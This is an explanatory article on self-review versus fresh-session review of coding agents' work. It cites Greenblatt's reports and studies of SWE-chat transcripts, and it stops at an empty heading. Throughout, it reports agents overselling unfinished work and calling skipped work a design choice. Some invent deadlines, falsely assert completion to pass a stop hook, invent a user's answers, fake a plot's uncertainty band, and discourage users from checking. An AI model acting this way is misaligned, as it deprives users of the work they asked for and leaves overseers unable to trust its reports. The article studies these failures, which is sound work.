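# Self-review and fresh-session review: why coding agents accept weaker work as a session goes on

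## Coding agents, sessions and two ways to review their work

A coding agent is a language model that reads, writes and runs code through tools, in many steps and with little human input. Given a task such as fixing a bug, it searches the files, edits them, runs the tests and reports that the job is done. There are two common ways to check whether it really is done. In self-review, the model judges its own work in the session that produced it. In fresh-session review, the same model or a different one judges the result in a new session, without the history of the work. Users report that self-review often approves work in which a fresh session finds serious faults, and researchers have measured versions of this gap in experiments. When the same model does both reviews, they differ almost only in the text the model has to work from.

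### One bug fix, from request to "done"

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. A harness makes it an agent. This is the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and controls when it can stop. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenAI's Codex are both harnesses. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop of gathering context, acting and verifying. The harness sends the model some text, and the model replies with text, a request to use a tool, or both. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the text and sends everything again. In Anthropic's account for developers, the loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. Unless the user has set up a further check, the harness then treats the work as done.

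A session is one continuous run of an agent, in which everything said and done so far can influence what comes next. The text sits in the context window, the limited amount that a model can take into account at once, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *Context windows* gives limits of 200,000 or 1 million tokens for the company's models, and the model's own output counts towards them. Text stays in the window between steps, so it accumulates as the session goes on. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same growth in Codex, where the model receives more text at each step as the conversation gets longer.

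A turn is one message in a conversation, labelled as coming from either the user or the assistant (the model). Anthropic also uses the word for one pass through the agent loop, and OpenAI uses it for everything between a user's message and the final reply. The labels matter more than how turns are counted. Claude Code's harness returns tool output to the model in user messages, so much of the text labelled "user" doesn't come from a person.

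*Models should verify each other*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, describes a program that serves several customers, or tenants, and stores earlier results in a cache, each under a key. If the key contains only a user number, user 7 at one customer and user 7 at another share an entry, and one may receive the other's data. The person using the coding agent asks it to fix the key. The agent edits the cache file, adds a test, runs the test suite, and reports that all tests pass and that the fix is correct.

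The slides give no token counts, but Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives them for a similar task, fixing a login bug. Its figures are representative values for a simulated session, not measurements. The table matches them to the steps of the caching fix.

| Stage | What enters the context window | Tokens added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | The harness's instructions, project conventions, notes from earlier sessions, lists of tools | 7,850 | 7,850 |
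| Request | The user's description of the bug | 45 | 7,895 |
| Investigation | The source files and tests, search results, rules that load with certain files | 8,170 | 16,065 |
| Diagnosis | The model's explanation of the cause | 800 | 16,865 |
| Edits | The changed code, the new test, messages from the code formatter | 1,220 | 18,085 |
| Test run | The full output of the test suite | 1,200 | 19,285 |
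| "Done" | The model's closing report | 400 | 19,685 |

The model's diagnosis, edits and report come to about 2,200 tokens, nearly fifty times the length of the user's request. The user sees the diagnosis and the edits, but only a one-line notice for each file the agent reads.

It is also a run in which the first attempt works. Suppose instead that the agent first adds the customer's display name to the key, breaks an older test, and then switches to the customer's ID number. The abandoned edit, the failing output and the model's reasons for both attempts all stay in the window. Many models also produce "thinking", working text that comes before the reply. With Anthropic's newer Opus and Sonnet models, this text also stays in the window by default, whereas earlier ones dropped it once the agent moved on to a new request.

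An hours-long session can outgrow even a large context window. The harness then uses compaction, replacing the earlier part of the session with a summary. In Anthropic's simulation, about 14,400 tokens of conversation shrink to about 1,700. The summary keeps the user's requests, important code snippets, errors and their fixes, and pending work, but drops full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. After compaction, according to Anthropic, Claude Code rereads up to five files, giving priority to the most recently changed. This restores some of the code but not the test output, so a later self-review may have to rely on a sentence in the summary saying that the tests passed.

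### What each reviewer has to work from

A second set of slides, UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, gives a request for each kind of review. For self-review, the user asks the agent to review the change it just made and say whether it missed anything. For fresh review, the user saves the patch (a proposed change to code) to a file and starts a new session with instructions to read that file and return only actionable findings. The agent can also start a separate session itself for a single job such as a review. This session is called a subagent, and only its final report enters the main session.

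For the caching fix, the two reviewers would have roughly this in their context windows:

| Material | Self-review | Fresh-session review |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | In the original words, or in summary after compaction | Only if someone passes it on, for example as a specification |
| Source files | As they stood when the agent read them | Those that the reviewer opens for itself |
| The failed first attempt | Present | Absent |
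| The diagnosis and the reasons for each choice | Present | Absent |
| Test results | Output of earlier runs | Only if the reviewer runs the tests or receives the output |
| The patch | Scattered over the edits that made it | In one piece |
| The statement that the fix is correct | Present | Absent |

The fresh-session review in the right-hand column also has a drawback. The new reviewer lacks the agent's justifications, but it also lacks what the agent learned. If the agent wrote an odd-looking line in the cache file because the obvious alternative broke an older test, the new session doesn't contain that fact.

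Some review sessions are fresher than others. According to Anthropic's documentation, a subagent in Claude Code normally starts with the project's instruction files, a snapshot of the repository's state and recent commits, and a task message from the main agent. If that message reads "I fixed the leak by adding the customer ID, please confirm", the subagent starts with the main agent's diagnosis. Claude Code also offers a kind of subagent called a fork, which inherits the entire conversation and so does not count as a fresh reviewer here.

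Comparisons between the two kinds of review can easily change several things at once, any of which could explain a difference in verdicts. The pair of requests from UT Austin differ in both history and wording, since one asks whether the agent missed anything and the other demands findings. The same slides list three benefits of a new context: the reviewer did not make the choices it is judging, old material no longer competes for attention, and the reviewer can have its own role. The caching example in UT Austin's other slides also changes the model, with Claude reviewing Codex's work or the other way round.

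### Three claims

Complaints that coding agents call their work finished too early tend to combine three logically separate claims. Evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

1. Self-review is more lenient than fresh-session review of the same work. To test this, one would take a set of patches and have each judged twice, by the session that wrote it and by a fresh session, with the same model and the same question. If self-review approves more of them, the claim holds. Nobody needs to know which patches are actually good. But the work does have to be the same, because an agent that approves its own easy patch while a fresh reviewer rejects a hard one shows nothing about leniency.

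2. An agent's standards fall as its session goes on. The observation needed here is that the same agent accepts work late in a session that it would have rejected early on. An experimenter could present an identical faulty patch after ten steps in some sessions and after two hundred in others. It isn't enough that worse code comes out of long sessions, since the hard parts may have been left until last, or early mistakes may have spread. Nor does the first claim imply this one: a model could go easy on its own work from the first minute and never change.

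3. A fresh reviewer is more accurate, not merely harsher. This needs an answer key, that is, independent knowledge of which patches are faulty, from thorough tests or from human experts. The fresh reviewer has to separate good patches from bad ones better than the self-reviewer does. Finding more faults won't settle it, because a reviewer that rejects everything also catches every fault.

The third claim reflects a practical worry. Anthropic recommends fresh reviewers but warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. The caching example in UT Austin's slides includes such a case. One of the reviewer's three findings is that no test covers two customers who share a user number. The agent rejects this finding and points to an existing test that covers that case and fails with the old key. UT Austin also describes a new context as useful for its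 independence but "not automatically smarter".

### Approval threshold and sensitivity

A reviewer can approve a bad patch for two reasons. It may have a low approval threshold, meaning it accepts work that does not look very good. Or it may have low sensitivity, meaning it is poor at telling good work from bad, wherever its threshold lies. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, distinguishes these two causes.

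The theory assumes that each patch gives the reviewer an impression of quality that falls somewhere on a scale. Good patches make better impressions than bad ones on average, but the two groups overlap. If each group forms a bell curve, sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks, and the threshold is the point above which the reviewer approves. Appalachian State University's *Theory of Signal Detectability* treats these as independent measures, so a reviewer can move its threshold without getting better or worse at telling good patches from bad ones.

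The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d prime"), the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Two approval rates are enough to calculate it:

d′ = z(share of good patches approved) − z(share of bad patches approved)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, namely the point with that share of the curve below it. So z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(20%) is about −0.84. (Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection* writes the subtraction the other way round because it measures z from the right-hand end of the curve. The result is the same.)

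Consider three reviewers. The figures are invented.

| Reviewer | Good patches approved | Bad patches approved | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a fresh reviewer | 90% | 20% | 1.28 − (−0.84) | 2.1 |
| B, with a lower threshold | 96% | 37% | 1.75 − (−0.33) | 2.1 |
| C, with less sensitivity | 79% | 35% | 0.81 − (−0.39) | 1.2 |

A reviewer that approves more bad patches does not necessarily have lower standards. B and C approve 37% and 35% of bad patches, against 20% for A, but only B has lower standards than A. B tells good patches from bad as well as A does and approves more of both. C approves more bad patches than A but fewer good ones, so it is worse at telling them apart. Its threshold is 0.21 standard deviations below the midpoint between the two curves, almost the same as A's (0.22), while B's is 0.71 below. Someone who tested the reviewers only on faulty code would wrongly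 conclude that C also had lower standards.

Reviewers with the same d′ can behave very differently. A Claremont Graduate University exercise gives three pairs of rates that all yield a d′ of about 1. Applied to patch review, the first would describe a reviewer that approves 85% of good patches and 52% of bad ones, the second a reviewer that approves 77% and 40%, and the third a reviewer that approves 30% and 6.5%. The third reviewer is far stricter than the first but no better at telling good patches from bad ones.

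The distinction affects how to improve a poor reviewer. Suppose stricter instructions moved B's threshold until it approved only 20% of bad patches. It would still approve about 89% of good ones, and would be as useful as A. Holding C to the same 20% would leave it approving only about 64% of good patches, so C needs better information or more ability.

According to Anthropic, a model's accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens in its context window grows. An agent late in a session might therefore accept more faulty code because it has become worse at telling good code from bad, even if its standards haven't changed. Distinguishing this explanation from falling standards requires testing the agent on good patches as well as bad ones.

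Some studies of reviewers don't report d′ and instead score the list of faults that a reviewer produces. Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that the reviewer reports. If a patch has ten real faults and a reviewer reports eight faults, six of them real, the reviewer's precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here about 67%. A reviewer that becomes harsher will usually gain recall and lose precision, so a rise in recall alone does not show that it has become more accurate.

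When reviewers give scores instead of a yes or no, researchers often use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the choice of threshold doesn't affect it. If the bell curves in the invented example have equal spread, A and B both have an AUROC of about 0.93, and C has 0.80.

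## What people running long agent sessions have reported

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a long account of agents that call unfinished work finished. It is based mostly on his own use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He uses "misaligned" in a mundane sense, to mean that the models oversell their work (describe it as more complete, correct or certain than it is), play down problems, and stop early while claiming to be done.

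Greenblatt's way of working is unusual. He gives agents large, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and many of these tasks are research rather than ordinary software engineering. He often runs the agents unsupervised for long periods in an orchestrator, a program in which a planning agent assigns jobs to worker agents. He says this probably makes the problems more common and more visible, and he expects far fewer of them when a person works closely with an agent on routine software. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less but is less competent on loosely specified tasks.

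The behaviour also occurred without the orchestrator. Greenblatt used Claude Code with its default settings and asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse" (a model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer questions about "B is A") and to run some further tests. He told it that it was working autonomously and should be thorough, but it often skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so in its report. On large tasks in general, the reports tended to be long lists of things done, sometimes with check marks. If a gap appeared at all, it might be in a limitations section, in words that didn't make clear that the agent had simply skipped something. The skipped parts were usually the trickier ones, where nobody could see at a glance whether the agent had done them. Greenblatt mostly saw this after an agent had already done a lot of work, which is relevant to whether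 standards fall during a session.

### A refactoring that changed almost nothing

Greenblatt's most detailed example is a refactoring, a change to the structure of existing code. He wanted Opus 4.5 to convert a Python project from mostly synchronous code, which waits for each operation to finish before starting the next, to asynchronous ("async") code, which can do other things while it waits. He also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points. The agent first wrote a plan that listed the changes, called for tests, and made it fairly clear that the whole project should end up async.

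The agent then wrote async versions of most of the functions and stopped. The program still used the old versions by default. The agent had added none of the interruptions and hadn't tested anything. The existing tests passed, but they ran the old code. When Greenblatt spot-checked the result, it didn't work.

In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept all the synchronous versions for backward compatibility. This was accurate, but the agent didn't mention that the rest of the program hadn't moved over to the new functions. Keeping old functions during such a move is a respectable way to carry out a large migration, so a reader could easily take the phrase for a design decision.

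Greenblatt asked how things now worked, and the answer didn't mention the missing parts either. Then he asked whether the agent had implemented the refactor, and it said it had not. He told it explicitly to remove the old versions and make everything async. It did only part of this and again didn't mention the rest when it finished. He had to prompt it several more times to check whether everything was complete.

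He suspects that the existing tests contributed to the second failure, since they still called the old functions. He guesses that training had taught the model not to edit tests or make them fail, and that switching the tests to the new functions would also have made it more obvious if the new code was broken. He describes the episode as a mixture of misalignment and lack of ability.

Another Claude Code user described nearly the same thing with Opus 4.6 in the replies to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* on the forum LessWrong. In this user's experience, the agent adds a new version of a function, switches some of the code to it, and declares the refactor complete while most of the program still uses the old version. When a refactor involved more than about 100 changes, the user had never seen the agent finish it or acknowledge that it hadn't, even with a 1-million-token context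 window.

### The reasons agents give

Under the default setup, the agents usually gave no reason for leaving something out. They gave reasons when something other than a human user, such as an AI reviewer, pointed out the omission. Greenblatt found the agents much more responsive to people, even when a person only hinted that something might need doing. The table lists the main justifications from his post and one from the Opus 4.6 user.

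| Justification | What the agent does | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Time constraints | Tells a reviewer that there is no time for the missing part | There was no deadline |
| Future work | Lists the missing part as something for later | The user had asked for it now |
| Documented limitation | Writes the problem down and treats it as settled | The problem is still there |
| Relaxed requirements | Solves an easier version of a hard task, sometimes without saying so | The easier version is typically of no value |
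| A new purpose | Keeps an experiment that doesn't meet the request and calls it, for example, a control | The experiment the user wanted is still missing |
| A harmless test failure | Dismisses a timeout, or calls a newly failing test a "pre-existing failure" | The timeout pointed to a real fault; the agent almost never checked whether the test had failed before |

Time constraints are the clearest case, because the agent made them up. Most of the other excuses are things a careful engineer might also write, since engineers often have good reason to postpone work or document limitations. "Future work" is a bad excuse here because the user told the agent to do the work now, which a reviewer who sees only the patch and the agent's description of it can't know. A fresh reviewer therefore needs the original request to recognise several of these excuses. Greenblatt says that AI reviewers often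 accept them, one of several limits he found in using such reviewers.

The same Opus 4.6 user also reported that the agent tends to identify the right solution to a design problem, call it too large or too slow, and apply a superficial fix instead. When the user makes it undo the fix, it implements the proper solution, usually in less time than the superficial one took. If that is accurate, the agent overestimates the work the proper solution requires, and the error favors the superficial fix.

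### A checklist and a condition for stopping

Greenblatt tried several ways to get Opus 4.5 to finish its work. He first gave it written instructions to be thorough and to overcome its bias towards stopping early, but it often didn't follow them.

Greenblatt next added an exit checklist that required the agent to check whether it had followed the instructions. This helped somewhat, and requiring it to start a reviewer subagent helped more. But the agent would go through part of the list, fix some of what it found and skip through the rest. He had to insist, repeatedly and quite aggressively, that it go back to the beginning of the list each time. It also wrote problems down instead of fixing them. If he gave it a budget, it used the budget as a reason to stop, so he suggests setting budgets much higher than one would otherwise want. He also started avoiding any wording that implied the agent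 should hurry.

The agent didn't follow the checklist properly without enforcement, so Greenblatt used a stop hook, a check that the harness runs when the agent tries to end its work. The hook blocked the agent from stopping unless the agent wrote a specific sentence saying, roughly, that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through the entire checklist. The agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it wasn't true.

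The hook has this weakness because it can check that the sentence is there but not whether it is true, so the decision to stop still depends on self-review. A hook that ran a test suite would avoid this, but only where a test suite can determine whether the work is done. The tasks that gave Greenblatt the most trouble were mostly ones for which no such test exists.

He got further by taking part of the decision away from the worker. A planning agent split the work into smaller tasks, checked what each worker had done and created a new task for anything missing. His final setup mostly dealt with the early stopping, but it made runs slower and added various kinds of bloat. He estimates that, in the worst cases, tailored measures resolved one aspect of the problem by about 80% and a related one by about 50%.

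The checklist also had to change with the model. A very thorough version did more harm than good with Opus 4.6, because the agent spent too long on unproductive checks. Without a thorough one, the agent still often skipped parts for no good reason. Greenblatt settled on a shorter checklist combined with separate reviews and new workers, and says he knows of no instructions that reliably avoid both problems.

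### What agents say when asked directly

The agent in the refactoring example admitted the gap as soon as Greenblatt asked about it. He gives other cases and says that agents typically admit right away, when asked, that they didn't complete the full instructions.

- An agent set up new development machines with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, and the agent reported that the task was done. Greenblatt later found that the machines weren't set up properly. When he asked, the agent knew that the script had failed.
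- An agent built a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer, but the questions gave away one of the intermediate answers. Asked to show some data, it presented a tidy sample without comment. Asked whether there were any issues, it named the fault at once.
- An agent merged several approaches to a task, one of which got its good score by blatant cheating. The agent described the approaches without flagging this and went on to merge and tune them. When Greenblatt asked about cheating, it said immediately that there had been some.

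In each case, the session already contained the information the model needed to find the fault, but the model didn't point out the fault unprompted. Some of the benefit users credit to a fresh context may therefore come from the question they ask the fresh reviewer.

It is less clear that the agent already knew about the gap, and Greenblatt is unsure. An error message can be in the context window without the model having drawn any conclusion from it, and the question may prompt that conclusion. Greenblatt also says that a request to look for issues sometimes makes an agent assume there must be one, and an agent once repeatedly asked him where the issue was when none existed. An agent that assumes every such question implies a problem might also admit to gaps in work it had finished. Greenblatt does not report how often this happens, which could be measured by asking the same question after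 tasks the agent had actually completed and counting the false admissions.

The explanations Greenblatt's agents gave of their own motives are even weaker evidence. When he questioned the invented time constraints, the model said it had been looking for an excuse to exit and agreed that this was bad behaviour. He doubts that Opus 4.5 understands its own workings well enough for this to mean much more than another AI's reading of the same transcript. A model that goes along with a critical user would give the same answer whatever the real cause. Greenblatt also had no way to check the stated motive, whereas he could check a claim that the refactor was incomplete by reading the code.

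Models also don't always admit their mistakes. One of the replies quotes Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who used Claude to write a paper. Eventually Claude found no more mistakes when he asked it to double-check. He also discovered that it had faked the uncertainty band on a plot by dropping a component it considered too large and smoothing the curve. Another reply points to incidents in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic's report on its tests of the model) that involved Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. In one incident, the model didn't admit a problem the first time the user asked. In another, it had never started a subtask, and when the user asked about the delay, it invented technical details and discouraged the user from checking. Another commenter answered that these incidents came from various snapshots of the model, not necessarily the finished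 version.

### The replies to Greenblatt's post

The most substantial pushback came from an employee of an AI lab who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned". They didn't dispute the behaviour and said the post had raised their estimate of how common it was, but they thought Greenblatt's way of working brings it out more reliably than most uses they had seen. Their main complaint was that the post didn't mention that current models, in their view, don't pursue hidden long-term goals or strategically undermine oversight, and generally admit mistakes when asked. The overselling looks to them like learned habits, which are easier to detect and less dangerous than a deliberate strategy.

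Greenblatt agreed with much of this. He had also written in the post that he did not see the behaviour as intentional sabotage, and he attributes it mainly to the way training rewards hard-to-check work. Their remaining disagreement is largely about how reassuring the absence of worse behaviour should be.

A reader on Redwood Research's site asked how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it accurately. The admissions help in some cases. In the refactoring example, the agent could tell the work was incomplete, because it said so a moment later. When an agent swaps a hard requirement for a worthless easy one, Greenblatt thinks it partly doesn't understand the task, and asking it directly may get no better answer.

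Greenblatt had written that he would consider a human colleague who behaved like this pathologically dishonest. A commenter also objected to this comparison, replying that a manager who sees 100 junior employees each make the same first mistake doesn't conclude that young people are pathological. The objection has some force for agents, since a new session doesn't normally remember corrections from the last one.

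### Complaints from new sessions

Few of these reports directly compare self-review with fresh-session review. The closest is *I asked Claude Code to refactor a feature it built last week*, by the pseudonymous developer Alvarito1983, who asked a new Claude Code session to extend a feature that another session had written six days earlier. The code worked and passed its tests, but the new session recommended cleaning it up first, citing inconsistent error handling, a duplicated block and a function that did more than its name suggested. The developer now routinely asks a new session for a review the next morning and says the criticisms are almost always right.

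This is weak evidence that self-review is more lenient. The developer doesn't report asking the original session for a review, so we have no self-review to compare with. The faults were also about tidiness in working code, and a model may be able to suggest similar improvements to almost any file.

Two replies to Greenblatt suggest that a harsher reviewer is often no more accurate. One commenter, who runs a company that uses AI to look for security problems, says that when a model can't find a real problem, it reports something that isn't one, such as missing authentication on a service designed to work without it. Another has Codex and Gemini review papers drafted with Claude, and finds these reviewers more critical than Claude, especially of Claude's own writing. But this commenter says they raise new issues in every round, many of which aren't real.

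### Greenblatt's forecast and newer models

In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that within a year these problems would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they would be virtually eliminated. Both estimates assume tasks as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones, so a model that could complete his 2026 tasks wouldn't be enough. He was more confident that early stopping would improve than that overselling would, and he thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where even human experts disagree about the result.

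One commenter on his post found that Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released within days, was less prone to solving only part of a task. The commenter had also heard from a company that builds training environments for Anthropic about new rules meant to prevent some of the behaviour.

The incidents in the Opus 4.7 system card got a worse reception. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, called them "rather serious alignment failures", though not signs of a universal goal. A LessWrong post, *Claude Mythos Preview was mocked by Greenblatt and Kokotajlo*, says the card's pages on Mythos Preview are similar in spirit to Greenblatt's description.

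Reports on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are mostly favourable about its persistence and ability. After two days, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described it as "relentlessly proactive" and willing to try almost any trick to reach its goal, which is evidence against a tendency to stop early. After a few weeks, Addy Osmani, in *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5*, called it the most capable model he had used for real work and reported that it had fixed a bug two earlier models missed. These reports give good reason to expect fewer half-finished refactors, but they provide little evidence about overselling, because a persistent agent can still exaggerate its results.

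Reports on conduct are less favourable. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in simulated business runs, not coding, Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models, but Fable 5 moved back towards them and rationalised bad behaviour. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5, which is closely related to Fable 5, behaved roughly as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos* reports no issues so far with Claude Opus 5, a later model, but advises readers not to assume that their experience will match anyone else's.

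In a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Greenblatt said he had expected bad behaviour to become rarer while the worst cases became more severe. He said this had roughly happened, except for a recent spike he hadn't foreseen. He cited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose system card appeared to show more misaligned behaviour of several kinds than its predecessor's. He was talking mainly about cheating and unauthorised hacking, so his remarks don't establish whether his forecast about unfinished work, which runs until April 2027, is correct.

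### How far these reports can be trusted

These accounts are good evidence that the behaviour exists. Greenblatt could see that the program still ran the old functions, though the agent had described its work as an "additive approach", and another user independently reported the same kind of half-finished migration with a later model. The accounts also show what to look for, such as skipped work described as a limitation, or a passing test that never runs the new code.

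We can't tell from these reports how often the problem occurs, because Greenblatt deliberately pushes models to their limits and people rarely write posts about sessions that ended with an accurate report. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5, but he warns that the comparison is difficult because his own work changed around the time he switched.

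The cause is just as uncertain. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context, and suggested that it might be trying to avoid compaction. Opus 4.6 stopped well before its limit, but his setup generally kept it from getting close, so he couldn't tell whether it would have done the same near the limit. Testing this would require runs of the same task that vary only the remaining context.

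## How often deployed agents overstate their work

To measure how often agents overstate their work, researchers need sessions that weren't selected for having problems. The main public source is SWE-chat, a dataset of sessions that open-source developers recorded while working in their own repositories. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that the dataset grew from 205 repositories in April 2026 to 707 in September, while the share of sessions from Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%. Two studies have used the dataset to check what agents tell their users. One looked for messages that give a false impression, and the other measured how much of the work an agent's closing report covers.

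### Severe overselling in 8,600 transcripts

In 2026, researchers searched 8,600 transcripts from SWE-chat and their own use of coding agents for the kind of behaviour Greenblatt had described. They counted an agent as overselling if a reasonable person who read only its messages would think the work was better, more complete or better verified than the transcript supports. Overselling doesn't have to be intentional, but the agent must have had an easy way to be accurate, such as saying "I did not run the tests".

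An agent oversells its work when the transcript contradicts its claim, as when one part of a service returns an error and the agent reports that everything works. It also oversells when it claims to have verified something it never checked. A vague hedge doesn't excuse either one, because the agent has to name the specific gap. The claim still counts as overselling if the agent admits the problem as soon as the user asks.

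A language model judged the transcripts. To write its instructions, the researchers gave Claude Fable a description of the behaviour and some annotated transcripts, then reviewed and partly rewrote Fable's detailed draft. They tested the instructions on 100 random transcripts, read cases that the judge had marked as severe, and compared its verdicts with a small set they had labelled by hand. After several rounds of changes, they had GPT-5.6 Sol check every severe case by writing the best argument that the agent had not oversold anything, then deciding whether the verdict should stand. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the instructions again. They chose Claude Opus 5 as the final judge.

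The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Overselling counted as severe if it was flagrant, as when an agent reads a failing test and reports success, or if it had serious consequences, as when the false claim covers untested code that is now running in production.

In one severe case, an agent in a planning session was supposed to interview the user and record the answers in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty answer sixteen times. Each time, the agent made up a choice and attributed it to the user. It then saved the decisions to the repository and presented a summary. When the confused user asked where the answers had come from, the agent admitted that it had invented them. The file was easy to remove, so little harm resulted, but the researchers classed the case as severe because the agent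 had no basis for what it wrote.

A milder case involved a missing link on a dashboard. The agent added the link, deployed the change and listed the link under "Verified working", although it had never seen the page, which required a login. The researchers counted this as overselling, but only barely, and did not rate it severe. The agent had good reason to expect the link to be there, and the user could check by looking. The 1.8% excludes cases like this one.

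The true rate of severe cases is probably higher than 1.8%. The sceptic reviewed only cases the judge had already called severe, so no similar check caught the ones the judge missed. The researchers also accepted a case as severe only if the transcript alone proved it, and they often couldn't see the rest of the code. They found omissions harder to detect than false statements, and decided not to measure laziness because it is hard to prove that an agent neglected something. They warn against comparing models because each model in the data worked on different tasks.

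The same study found that agents sometimes weaken or skip the review of their own work, and that severe cases of this were about as common as severe overselling.

### What closing reports leave out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) used an early release of SWE-chat, with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, to compare three records of each session: the plan the agent stated, the log of what it did, and its final message to the user. The harness writes the log, so the agent can't embellish it.

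On average, the final message referred to 9.4% of the logged actions. This figure is low mostly because the messages are short, and few developers would want one that listed every file the agent opened. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. Because the method matches each claim to at most one action, four claims can cover at most 7% of 59 actions, even if all four are accurate.

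A second measure has a similar limit. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model only the final message, asked it which kinds of action the message implied, and compared its answer with the log. The average F1 was 0.20. A model that listed only four of 59 actions, all correctly, would have perfect precision but only 7% recall, for an F1 of 0.13.

Omissions from the agent's final message are also a poor predictor of whether the developer will later change or remove its code. In sessions where the developer did so, the message left out about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than in other sessions. The paper's abstract reports no relationship, but the results section reports this small one.

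The study also tests whether an agent's final message fits its plan better than it fits the log. It reduces all three records to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, makes the edit and stops, but reports an edit and a test run. Both reported steps appear in the plan, in that order, but only the edit appears in the log. The index is the share of reported steps found in the plan minus the share found in the log, which here is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive value means that the message is closer to the plan.

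Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was exactly zero, so final messages did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But the index tended to be higher when the agent had departed further from its plan, with a correlation of about 0.55. In the sessions where the agent departed furthest, the final messages resembled the abandoned plan more than the work.

Some of this correlation is built into the index. The index can be positive only when an agent has departed from its plan, because if the agent carries out the whole plan in order, any sequence of steps in the plan is also in the log. So some correlation would probably appear even if agents ignored their plans when writing the final message. The index also compares types of action, so it can't show whether any particular statement is false.

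*AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, describes a related case. An agent running GPT-5.5 revised its product over several rounds, then went back to the third version because the later ones scored worse. Its final report still described changes that were not in the version it delivered. The agent had worked on those changes, so a reviewer would have to open the delivered code, not just the log, to notice the problem.

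### A judge that was too lenient

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims in the final messages were false. They used simple rules to judge some of the claims and a language model to judge the rest by looking for an action in the log that supported each one. To check the model, they had a person judge a sample of 99 of the same claims without seeing its verdicts.

The check failed. The model marked 67% of the claims as supported, while the human coder marked 36%. They agreed on 56% of the claims, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.185. In most of the disagreements, the model marked a claim as supported and the human did not.

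The full analysis had classified 35.3% of claims as unsupported. After the failed check, the researchers reported this number but drew no conclusions from it, which is why they call the messages thin rather than false. The human coder's figure can't replace it, because the 99 claims were chosen to cover the model's different verdicts and don't represent all claims. The table shows some of the claims the coder examined.

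| Claim in the final message | Actions in the log | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | Searches through the test files, but no test run | Unsupported |
| Changes pushed to the remote repository | Edits and a status check, but no push | Unsupported |
| Pull request created | Inspection of earlier automated test runs, but no new pull request | Unsupported |
| Merge resolution committed | A merge, edits, a commit and a push | Supported |

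Any study that uses a model as judge could have the same problem, including the one behind the 1.8%. That study used a more elaborate procedure and checked severe cases carefully, but its sceptic could only remove cases. If its judge was as lenient as this one, the study would have missed a good deal of overselling.

### Asking about the work instead of counting actions

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used factual questions about each session instead of counting actions, which would treat a trivial file search and a failed test as equally important. Agents worked on 37 software tasks in four stages: investigating, fixing, testing and reporting, and assessing the remaining risks. After each stage, a language model answered questions about what had happened so far, such as which test scripts the agent had created and what each one did.

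The model answered 92.7% of the questions correctly when it had the full record of the session, but only 52.0% when it had just the user's instructions and the agent's reports. The agents themselves, questioned in a separate copy of the session, answered 93.6% correctly. Like Greenblatt's agents, they could state the facts when asked but had not put them in their reports.

Even in 30 tasks where the final code passed hidden tests, reading only the reports lowered scores by 34.8 percentage points. The gap was similar, at 36.1 points, when Xu and colleagues kept only questions that two language models had both judged relevant to supervising the agent. In one session, the agent had noticed that changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices for certain kinds of account, but its progress reports didn't convey this.

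Human annotators found that the largest group of missing facts were ones the reports had mentioned in too little detail. A fresh reviewer who reads the agent's report therefore learns only part of what the agent learned, even if every sentence in the report is true.

### Developers' own tests

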